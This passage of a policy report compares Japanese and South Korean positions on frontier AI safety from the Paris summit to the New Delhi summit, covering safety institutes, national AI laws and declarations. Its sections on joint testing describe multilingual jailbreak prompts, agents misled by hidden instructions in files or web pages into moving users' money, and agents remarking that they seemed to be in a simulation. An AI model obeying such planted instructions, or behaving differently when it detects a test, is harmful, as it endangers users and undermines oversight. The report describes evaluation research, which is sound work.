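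Yoo spoke on 10 February in a session called "Scaling a Competitive and Sustainable AI Ecosystem Worldwide". The other speakers included Lisa Su, chief executive of the American chipmaker AMD, and Aiman Ezzat, who runs the French consulting company Capgemini. Nyalleng Moorosi, a researcher at the DAIR institute, also took part, according to the Global Green Growth Institute (GGGI, 2025), a Seoul-based intergovernmental organisation whose director-general was on the panel.

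Yoo spoke mainly about AI's power use. He told the session that AI systems worldwide already used about as much electricity as a whole country and that studies suggested this could rise as much as tenfold, according to The Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue*. To address this, South Korea planned to develop AI chips that perform well on little power, and Yoo proposed international cooperation on sustainable AI.

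Yoo's remarks followed closely from Lee's offer on low-power chips at the Seoul summit and suited the same Korean industry. Yoo wanted to reduce AI's energy use with new hardware, while the observatory that the Paris statement welcomed would measure it.

He went on to describe South Korean policies that he thought made AI sustainable:

- the AI Basic Act, a general law on AI that he presented as the second of its kind in the world
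- a national computing centre, which the government and companies planned to set up in 2025
- AI education from primary school up to the training of specialists
- the Digital Inclusion Act, which he linked to social and economic sustainability

Most of these belong to the adoption and inclusion agenda, and only the AI Basic Act has much to do with the safety of AI models. But the organisers chose the session's title, and a speaker on competitiveness and sustainability would not normally bring up biological weapons. Yoo's silence on frontier safety is therefore weak evidence of his government's view.

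Yoo's bilateral meetings are more informative, because he and his counterparts could choose the subjects. He and Lynn Parker, a senior official in the White House science office, reviewed scientific cooperation between their countries and exchanged information on AI policy. He also met Singapore's digital minister and the European Commission's vice-president for technology sovereignty and security. Subjects at these meetings included joint technology development, mutual recognition of standards, and Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The Asia Business Daily mentioned no discussion of risk thresholds or dangerous capabilities in any of the meetings. Officials may also have discussed safety, but the newspaper's article drew on an announcement by Yoo's ministry, which evidently wanted the Korean public to hear about technology cooperation.

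Yoo's work after returning home had a similar emphasis. On 20 February he submitted the Ministry of Science and ICT's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (Plan to Strengthen National AI Capacity by Expanding AI Computing Infrastructure, 2025) to South Korea's National AI Committee. The ministry described an intensifying global contest for leadership in AI and argued that the DeepSeek shock had opened a new phase in which South Korea might catch up. South Korea's models were still at least a year behind those of the United States, and the country had far too little computing power to develop high-performance ones. The ministry proposed more computing power, better models, more specialists and flagship projects to spread AI through the economy.

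South Korea's plan to build frontier AI helps explain why a South Korean minister in Paris would spend his time on chips and research partnerships. A government with such a plan may still care about the dangers of frontier AI, and may have more reason to.

### Signing without Washington

Neither government appears to have explained publicly why it signed a statement that the United States refused to sign. Some other signatories did explain their decision, including Australia, another American ally, in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*.

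The closest thing to a South Korean explanation for signing the Paris statement is an article in The Asia Business Daily, which described the statement as a set of concrete plans based on the Seoul summit's three values of safety, innovation and inclusion. On that view, South Korea was signing a follow-up to its own summit. The description is generous, since the statement had dropped the Seoul ministers' passages on severe risk. The newspaper also reported that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign because they saw the text as regulatory, but Britain gave a different reason.

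The crisis in Seoul may also have made signing the easier choice. A caretaker government needs little debate to sign a text that follows from existing policy. Refusing would have meant breaking with that policy and with most of South Korea's partners, and an acting president had little authority to do that.

Japan had a different reason for caution, since it depends on the United States for its defence and was hoping to avoid new tariffs. Ishiba had met Trump at the White House on 7 February, four days before the French published the statement and its list of signatories. Japan signed anyway, probably because it expected no serious friction with Washington over a non-binding text, though it may have cared enough about the statement to accept some. There is no public evidence that Washington asked Japan or South Korea not to sign.

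Japan was also closer to the American position on regulation than its signature might suggest. Its government puts innovation first and prefers flexible, non-binding guidance to detailed legal rules (CSIS, 2025). A commentary in The Republic of Agora (2025) described Japan in February as "hitting the brakes" on AI regulation, like the United States and the EU. Ishiba's ambition to make Japan the friendliest country for AI was consistent with Vance's speech. Since the Paris statement contains no regulations, Japan could sign it and still pursue this policy. South Korea had already passed its AI Basic Act, so it had even less reason to fear a non-binding text.

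### Japan and South Korea compared

The table lists the four kinds of evidence for each country. It includes Japan's meeting in Tokyo because it took place in the same month.

| Evidence | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | A parliamentary vice-minister in Paris; a cabinet minister in person and the prime minister by video in Tokyo | The science minister in Paris, with a regulator and company executives also due to attend |
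| Wording | No record of Matsumoto's remarks in Paris; in Tokyo, Ishiba on information manipulation and data leaks | Power use, low-power chips and national AI policy |
| Signature | Signed the Paris statement, with no known explanation | Signed the Paris statement, with no known explanation |
| Proposals and resources | Joint leadership of the language test; the Tokyo meeting, reporting framework and Partners' Community | Participation in the language test; an offer of cooperation on sustainable AI |

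Judging by the rank of its delegates, South Korea took the Paris summit more seriously than Japan did, despite being in a constitutional crisis. Japan did more on safety that month, but mostly through technical bodies and a process it had founded. The reporting framework is the most substantial item in the table, because developers of advanced AI are asked to explain what they do about risk. South Korea's institute worked on the same joint test as Japan's, and South Korea later bid to lead the institute network, whose leadership remained undecided from the Paris summit until July.

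No known remarks by Japanese or South Korean politicians that February dealt with weapons, loss of control or risk thresholds. The omission reflects worse on South Korea, which had co-hosted the summit where governments set Paris as the date for proposals on thresholds. South Korea also sent a minister to Paris who could have asked what had become of those proposals. Matsumoto may have asked, but Japan had never championed thresholds, and Ishiba did not raise them in Tokyo.

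## Safety testing and national AI laws between the two summits

On 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit opened, Yoo Sang-im announced that South Korea would use it to propose taking over the leadership of the institute network. No other Korean offer from that month had as much to do with frontier safety. Yoo wanted a larger part for South Korea in debates on AI governance, and also planned to discuss an Asia-Pacific innovation forum with Japan, according to Choonsik Yoo (2025), in *South Korea seeks to lead global AI safety institute network, minister says*. (The MLex reporter shares the minister's surname.)

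### South Korea's bid to lead the institute network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was less than three months old. Institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States had launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations and builds on the statement of intent that leaders had adopted in Seoul. Slides from South Korea's AI Safety Institute list three areas of work: AI-generated content, the testing of AI systems, and risk assessment for advanced systems. The United States held the chair, but by the time of Yoo's announcement it had a new administration with little interest in AI safety, so the chair might well have become available.

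No public record shows that Yoo made the proposal in Paris, and South Korea did not get the post. The Korean institute's slides show the chair as undecided from the summit until July. On 21 February Kim Myuhng-joo, the institute's director, said the uncertainty might last a few more months but the network was in less danger than it seemed. Members had held all their planned events in Paris and agreed to meet again in Vancouver, as Choonsik Yoo (2025) reported in *AI safety institute network not endangered, despite uncertainty, South Korean official says*.

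Kim and Murakami Akiko, the head of Japan's institute, attended the Vancouver meeting in July, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Kim said in Choonsik Yoo's *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (2025) that members agreed to continue their joint research even though their governments' policies were diverging, and that the United Kingdom was to take over from the United States after November.

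The announcement shows that South Korea wanted a leading role in safety research, but it is weaker evidence than a formal bid because the other members may never have had to consider it.

### A new name without "safety"

At the Vancouver meeting, members also discussed a new name for the network. Britain had dropped "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States had done the same in June, renaming its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some members opposed the proposal, though it is not clear which, and it failed.

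By December the opposition had ended. After a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's evolving priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with AI. It also links the work to public trust, which it calls vital to AI adoption. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) describes the change as one of several similar ones. The July proposal had followed the British and American rebranding, so the network probably changed its name partly to align with those two governments.

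The network issued its next statement on 12 February 2026, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute published the statement as *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. It begins with the need to "build trust and support confident adoption", whereas the network's founders had set out to advance AI safety.

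Most of the statement is about good scientific practice. The network's members agreed that evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, describe their methods so that others can repeat it, estimate uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. Almost 21 months after Seoul, they left open whether an evaluation should use a risk model, which is a theory of how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. The thresholds planned in Seoul depend on such models, because deciding when a capability becomes intolerable requires some idea of the harm it would do.

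The network's members planned to meet at the New Delhi summit to compare lessons and set priorities, but no account of that meeting seems to have appeared. The United Kingdom is still the network's coordinator in 2026. The network met in Seoul later that year, during a machine learning conference, and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists a paper on an open question from each of the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes, but none from the Japanese or Korean institutes.

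### Testing models in several languages

The network's main practical work was joint testing, in which institutes from several countries test the same models and compare their results. The network published three exercises, all before August 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise as of October 2026.

American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model on mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. It did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The pilot report lists no contribution by Japan or South Korea.

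The second exercise was the language test that the network presented in Paris. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The testers translated 699 English prompts, in whole or in part, into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Human reviewers judged whether each response was relevant and avoided enabling harm.

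On average, reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. Jailbreaking was the worst category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of these prompts acceptably.

The institutes also tested whether another AI model could replace human reviewers, who are slow and expensive. Its ratings differed from the human ratings on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, the highest rate for any language, and on 6.7% of the Korean ones. It often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a named person's hair, and the model being tested explained the practical requirements and recommended legal advice. The AI reviewer accepted this response, but the human reviewer did not.

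A separate part of the exercise used more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 hacking tasks for AI agents, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

Japan did much more of this work than South Korea. It co-led the language strand, helped translate the prompts and ran its own tests in Japanese to check whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Some of the prompts came from AnswerCarefully, a dataset from Japan's National Institute of Informatics. South Korea's institute reviewed the Korean responses, wrote the analysis of them and translated cybersecurity prompts, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran either model.

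### Testing AI agents

The network's third exercise, published in July 2025 to accompany the Vancouver meeting, examined agents, which can use tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the one on cyberattacks.

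For the fraud and leakage strand, the testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Japanese and Korean. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were harmless requests that an agent could carry out carelessly, for example by posting a set of tweets without noticing that one contained a password.

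The larger model, whose weights are private, passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller open model passed 23%. These pass rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of attempts at harmless tasks failed in execution. Each result came from a single run.

This time South Korea did more than Japan. Its institute tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected safety. It tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with five runs at each, and found no significant difference. It also compared models of different sizes. Larger models generally passed more often, but one did worse on fraud than its smaller version. The Korean testers could not explain this and suspected that the automated judge had mislabelled some results. Japan's institute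 checked the English reviews and handled the Japanese translation and analysis, but there is no record that it ran a model.

In the cyberattack strand, British, European and Australian testers ran two open models on 40 professional-level hacking puzzles and 79 easier ones. They varied the tools, instructions and computing budget, but the choice of puzzles affected scores most. When the models failed on the hard set, one had usually run out of budget, while the other had usually stopped long before reaching its limit. Doubling the first model's budget hardly raised its score, which suggests that it was using the budget unproductively. South Korea's institute helped analyse the records of these runs.

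South Korea and Singapore then ran a test of their own. Singapore AISI published the first account, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, on 19 January 2026, four weeks before the New Delhi summit. The full paper is *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). Three agents performed 12 routine office and personal tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund, and nobody tried to trick them. Each institute built its own version of the test to see whether the findings depended on the set-up.

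No agent completed every task both correctly and safely. Agents often finished a job but opened records they did not need or sent information to the wrong people. The institutes therefore scored correctness and safety separately. They also left out safety questions about steps an agent never reached, because an agent that did not send an email had no chance to leak information in it.

| Exercise | Models tested | Japan's part | South Korea's part |
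|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | None named | None named |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Co-led the language strand and ran its own tests | Translation, review and analysis |
| Agents, July 2025 | Two agents on fraud and leaks; two open models on cyberattacks | Translation, review and analysis | Ran its own variations; review and analysis |
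| Data leakage, January 2026 | Three agents | Not involved | Designed and ran it with Singapore |

The division of work in the first three rows comes from Adan and colleagues, who relied on published reports. Those reports may leave out some of the institutes' work.

### How close the tests came to severe risks

None of these exercises tested whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or whether it could evade human oversight, the two dangers that the Seoul ministers had singled out. Some agents produced comments that they seemed to be in a simulation, which matters for oversight because a model might behave differently when it detects a test. But the testers noticed these comments by accident and treated them mainly as a reason to build more realistic tests.

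The hacking tasks were the closest to frontier safety testing, but the testers ran them on open models, and Seah and colleagues state that capabilities were not the main focus. Most of the other work concerned ordinary crime, privacy and reliability.

The language results still matter for severe risks, because a safeguard against helping with a pathogen is of little use if a person can get round it by asking in Korean. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, cites the second exercise for this reason. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The Japanese and Korean institutes had thus helped develop methods that others could use to test for weapons risks, though they had not tested for those risks in these exercises.

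In October 2025, Kim said that safety institutes were shifting their focus from theoretical threats posed by foundation models (the general-purpose models on which other AI products run) to security risks such as malicious use, as Choonsik Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*. Such a shift leaves room for work on cyberattacks and weapons, but probably less for work on loss of control.

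### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, covers those dangers. Governments nominate experts to a panel that advises its writers. For the 2025 edition, South Korea nominated Lee Kyoung Mu, a professor, and Japan nominated Kitano Hiroaki of Sony. The South Korean institute's slides mention a proposal to cooperate on a Korean version of the report.

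Kim used the report in *Toward a Safer Global AI Ecosystem and Digital Citizenship* (Kim, 2025), a presentation to a Korean forum later that year. His slides list loss of control as a risk from malfunction, and information about weapons of mass destruction as a risk from malicious use. Kim, a senior Korean official, thus publicly named the two dangers that Korean and Japanese politicians had not mentioned in February.

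Both countries again nominated experts for the second edition, which came out in early February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. The United States declined to endorse it, although an American representative had sat on the panel for the first. Japan and South Korea thus stayed with an assessment of severe risks after their main ally withdrew its support. This required little of them, since a nomination takes up one expert's time and does not oblige a government to act on the findings. In May 2026 the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a state think tank, helped organise a discussion of the new edition in Seoul and described it in *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026).

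### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Japan and South Korea both had new national AI laws by the time of the New Delhi summit. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, less than four weeks before Bae Kyung-hoon, Yoo's successor as science minister, presented Korean AI policy at the summit. Much of the act promotes the AI industry by supporting data centres, training data and specialists. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content and sets duties for "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care, hiring and lending.

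Article 32, the part that concerns frontier AI, applies to systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, a threshold set by the implementing decree. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10<sup>25</sup>, a tenth as much.

A company above the Korean threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. These duties resemble the voluntary promises companies made in Seoul, and of the two countries, only South Korea has turned part of those promises into law.

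Unlike the Seoul commitments, Article 32 sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. Its threshold is based on the resources that went into a model, which are easier to check than what the model can do but are only a rough guide to danger. The threshold is also so high that it will probably affect American companies before Korean ones, since the science ministry estimated in 2025 that Korean models were at least a year behind.

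The maximum fine under the act is 30 million won, or about 20,000 US dollars, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that neglects its duties under Article 32 risks a fine only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem. Such a fine is trivial for the largest developers, so the act helps frontier safety mostly by giving the ministry information.

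The act also gave the safety institute a legal basis. Under Article 12, which Kim quotes, the science minister "may" operate an institute to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks and to maintain trust in AI, but is not required to. The institute's tasks include defining risks, researching evaluation methods, cooperating with other countries and supporting compliance with Article 32. In Kim's outline, its evaluations end with recommendations to companies, not orders.

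### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, three months after Ishiba promised such a law in his message to the Friends Group. The act aims to improve people's lives and strengthen the economy by promoting AI research, development and use. It created a headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, to direct AI policy.

Article 3 of the act mentions that AI could be used in crime, leak personal information or infringe copyright, and calls for transparency and other measures to prevent such problems. The act does not mention weapons or loss of control, sets no computing threshold and imposes no special duties on the developers of the largest models. The government may investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and may advise the companies involved. Businesses are supposed to cooperate, but the act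 contains no penalties for those that refuse.

In December 2025 the cabinet adopted the basic plan that the act requires. The plan repeats Ishiba's ambition to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Its priorities are wider use of AI in government and business and stronger domestic development. The cabinet also promised trustworthy AI, with a stronger safety institute and continued work on the Hiroshima process.

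Japan's government may take AI risk seriously even though its AI Promotion Act has no penalties. Companies in Japan have reasons to follow official guidance that a foreign developer may not share, and existing laws on crime, privacy and copyright still apply to AI. But a frontier AI developer that ignored official advice about a biological risk would not be breaking the Act, whereas South Korea's law at least gives the ministry a basis for demanding an assessment.

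### Technical work and political weight

CSIS found that safety work continued at the edges of the Paris summit while leaders talked about other things. Events over the following year give that view some support. The Japanese and Korean institutes continued to test models, and the network survived a change of name and leader. The United States also remained a member, although it had refused to sign the Paris statement and would not endorse the second safety report. As a technical body, the network could keep the Americans involved partly because it required so little of them.

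Neither the Japanese nor the South Korean institute could stop a company from releasing a model, and neither led the network. When South Korea's institute opened in November 2024, Kim promised that it would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director*. The newspaper also noted that the institute had a small staff compared with Britain's, which then had 130 people.

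Kim expected the Korean institute's funding to rise sharply in 2026 and planned to use the money to expand testing. In June 2026 the institute signed an agreement with OpenAI on assessing AI in high-risk sectors, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026). It also agreed to work with Anthropic on evaluating models and agents, according to Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* (2026). These agreements could help the institute test more advanced AI systems, depending on what the companies let it examine.

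The technical work was therefore more than a token effort, but it did not replace what ministers had promised in Seoul. Engineers can measure how often an agent leaks a password, but deciding how much risk from a pathogen or a runaway system is too much is a political choice, and neither government gave its institute the authority to make it. The institutes' work on languages was reflected more clearly in New Delhi, where AI companies voluntarily committed to strengthen multilingual evaluations, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Such evaluations make AI safer for people who do not speak English and help companies sell it to them.

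## What the New Delhi declaration said and why almost everyone endorsed it

The New Delhi declaration is mainly about spreading AI and its benefits, and none of the initiatives it mentions is binding. India published it on 21 February 2026, the day after the AI Impact Summit closed. The government had delayed it by a day to collect more signatories, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

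Negotiators had settled the wording before the summit opened, so nothing that Japanese or Korean politicians said in New Delhi could have changed it. The revised draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, has no list of endorsers and otherwise differs from the final version only in minor points of spelling and grammar.

### The seven pillars

The official text, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has a section on each of seven pillars, which the hosts called chakras. Each section gives an aim and at least one related initiative.

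| Pillar | Aim | Related initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Affordable access to what countries need to build and use AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Wide adoption, partly through open-source applications | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses |
| Secure and Trusted AI | AI that people can trust | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note |
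| Science | Fewer barriers to AI research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for Social Empowerment | Knowledge and services for all parts of society | A platform for exchanging good practice |
| Human Capital | Training, AI literacy and retraining | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | AI that uses less energy and costs less | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

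The endorsers mostly "take note of" or "recognize" these initiatives, so a government could endorse the declaration without joining any of them. Far fewer governments backed the separate documents than backed the declaration. Twenty-five countries and organisations endorsed the charter, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India.

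### Security, industry and the Trusted AI Commons

"Secure and Trusted AI" is the pillar closest to frontier safety. The endorsers describe secure, trustworthy and robust AI as "foundational to building trust" and to getting the most benefit from it. They recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that allow innovation while promoting the public interest. They also say a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important, without naming any.

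AI security usually means protecting a system from attackers, such as thieves trying to copy a model or hackers who feed it hidden instructions. Safety also covers harm from a system that nobody has attacked. A model on well-guarded servers could still explain to a paying customer how to make a pathogen, or act against its developer's wishes. National security would include the pathogen risk, but the declaration doesn't use that term.

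The declaration relies on industry but provides no fallback if companies drop their promises. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. Its highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute grades companies by its own standards, so the grades are less informative than the finding that the commitments had weakened.

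The Trusted AI Commons is a shared collection of resources for checking AI systems, meant to include evaluation tools, benchmarks, red-teaming frameworks, auditing instruments and methods for reducing bias. Anyone may use them, but they are mainly for countries that cannot afford to develop their own. India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and volunteers contribute the material. Members have no duty to use the tools, and the arrangement creates no legal liability. These details come from *India AI Summit*, a commentary by the Centre for Public Policy Research (CPPR), an Indian think tank.

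By February 2026, 22 countries and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, had endorsed the Commons. Japan and the United Kingdom were among them, but the United States was not. CPPR names only some of the 22 and does not mention South Korea, so South Korea's position is unclear. Japan's endorsement of the Commons is more informative than its endorsement of the declaration, because Japan endorsed the Commons without the United States.

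Japan also helped lead the work behind the pillar. It co-chaired the Safe and Trusted AI Working Group, which prepared the guidance note, as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirmed in a July 2026 joint statement with India. The programme for IIT Madras' *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), a meeting of the group held that December, lists Iida Yoichi as the Japanese co-chair and includes a discussion of an "AI Safety Commons". Two months later, "Trusted" had replaced "Safety" in the Commons' name, and the working group's "Safe" pillar had become "Secure" in the declaration. No public record shows who asked for these changes or whether Japan objected.

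### Counting the words

The table compares the Indian ministry's text with the copy of the Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The counts include headings but not the lists of signatories.

| Word | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 2 | 0 |
| safety | 4 | 0 |
| risk or risks | 1 | 0 |
| frontier | 0 | 0 |
| secure or security | 2 | 4 |
| voluntary | 1 | 10 |

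Singh and colleagues found 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi declaration. Their figure for Paris equals the number of times "safe" and "safety" appear in the statement.

The zeros show that the endorsers made no explicit commitment on safety or risk. The omission was probably deliberate, since the drafters were working with a group with "Safe" in its name.

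But a count can't show why a word disappeared or what any one government wanted. It can also miss safety work that goes by another name, such as the red-teaming tools in the Commons. And it exaggerates the change since Paris, because the Seoul passages on severe risk were already gone from the Paris statement, and one of that statement's four uses of "safety" was in the name of the Bletchley summit. Most of what governments dropped between Paris and New Delhi was their praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits and their promise to keep working on risks to information integrity.

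### Who endorsed the declaration

The declaration had 88 endorsements on 21 February, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The figure of 86 reported the same day excludes the two signatories that are not countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

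The later list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has 92 entries, 90 of them countries. It includes Japan, South Korea, the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. China endorsed the text although, according to Perrigo (2026) in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, it was "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

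Fifty-one of the 58 countries that signed the Paris statement appear on the New Delhi list. The other seven include South Africa, Nigeria and Thailand. As with the Paris list, a missing name does not prove that a government refused.

### Why the United States could endorse it

Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit on 20 February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States still endorsed the declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the Trump administration may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, which would have made it easier for the United States to endorse.

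The drafters probably also won endorsements by leaving some subjects out. In Paris, the Americans had reportedly disliked the references to inclusivity, diversity, the environment and the United Nations. The New Delhi declaration contains none of those words, nor the word "inclusive", and does not mention human rights or gender equality. The closest it comes to environmental policy is a passage on energy efficiency and natural resources, which a government can support simply to save money.

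Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its refusal to sign in Paris, when it said the text was too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. The New Delhi declaration has less on governance and only general phrases about security. Either Britain had reasons in Paris that it did not give, or by 2026 it no longer saw a weak text as a reason to refuse.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, told the news agency AFP that American support showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Singh and colleagues saw the same support as evidence that India had balanced rival approaches to AI. Both may be right, because India won broad agreement by asking governments for very little, which also suited companies that did not want new rules.

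Japan's and South Korea's endorsements in New Delhi are therefore much weaker evidence of their views on frontier safety than their signatures in Paris, where they accepted a text that their main ally had rejected. In New Delhi they took the same public position as Washington, and the text was loose enough that a government could endorse it whether it rejected global AI governance or wanted more of it. A refusal by either country would have been informative, but their endorsements are consistent with almost any view of frontier safety.

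Japan and South Korea were also close to the United States on the supply of AI hardware. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both were already members of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of computer chips, when India joined during the summit.

### The declaration in Japanese

In a one-page summary, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the declaration's third pillar as promoting *anzen de shinrai dekiru AI*. *Shinrai dekiru* means "trustworthy", and *anzen* can mean either "safe" or "secure". The translation is correct, but a Japanese reader could easily think the declaration was about safety, an idea that the English drafters had avoided.

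The Japanese government uses *anzen* for "safe" elsewhere. In the Japanese text of her message to the summit, Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae spoke of AI that is *anzen*, *anshin* (roughly "peace of mind") and trustworthy. The English version, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), has "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", which pairs *anzen* with "safe" and *anshin* with "secure". A heading in the July joint statement with India uses "Safety" in English, and the ministry's Japanese summary, *AI協力に関する日印共同声明（概要）*, uses *anzensei*, from the same root as *anzen*.

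The translator could have avoided the ambiguity by using the loanword *sekyuriti*, as Takaichi did when she mentioned information security. But *anzen* is the ordinary word, and the translator may have chosen it out of habit. The choice is not evidence that Japan had tried to keep "safe" in the English text.

The summary also leaves out the industry measures and the Trusted AI Commons, though Japan had endorsed the Commons and co-chaired the group behind it. The ministry had to cut something to fit all seven pillars on one page, but it missed a chance to tell Japanese readers about the part of the summit's trustworthy AI work in which Japan had been most involved.

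### What AI companies promised

On 19 February India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary promises by AI companies. The first is to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second is to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected.

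Both commitments could be useful. Data on use might reveal patterns of misuse as well as economic effects, and the institute network had found that safeguards often work less well outside English. But companies had agreed in Seoul to set risk thresholds and to withhold a dangerous model, and the New Delhi commitments include neither promise. Perrigo noted that they also did not overtly mention the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on AI risks.

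Thirteen companies signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI. *The Big Picture*, a review of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, names 11 of them, none of them Japanese or Korean. There appears to be no public list of all 13, so the other two could include a Japanese or Korean company. If not, Korean participation fell from two companies in Seoul to none in New Delhi, while Japan again had none. This would be weak evidence about either country's view of safety, because the commitments deal with other subjects and it is not known which companies India invited.

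### Did the summit abandon frontier safety?

Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, told Nolan that people in the corridors had talked about child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks were missing from the official outcome. The government's list of documents, IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, does include a paper on child safety, but no title on the list refers to weapons or loss of control.

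The omission looks worse because governments had more evidence about frontier AI than in 2023 but wrote less about it. The second International AI Safety Report had come out earlier that month, and Bengio presented it in New Delhi. At the same summit, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away.

The organisers and their supporters began from the needs of countries that do not build frontier models. Vaishnaw presented the company commitments as a way to make AI inclusive and responsible. Singh and colleagues argue that competition between developers of large models is important but not the most relevant subject for the Global South. A health ministry with too few doctors, for example, wants to know which AI tools have worked in similar clinics and what they cost to run. It also needs patients to trust these tools, because patients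 won't benefit from a tool they refuse to use.

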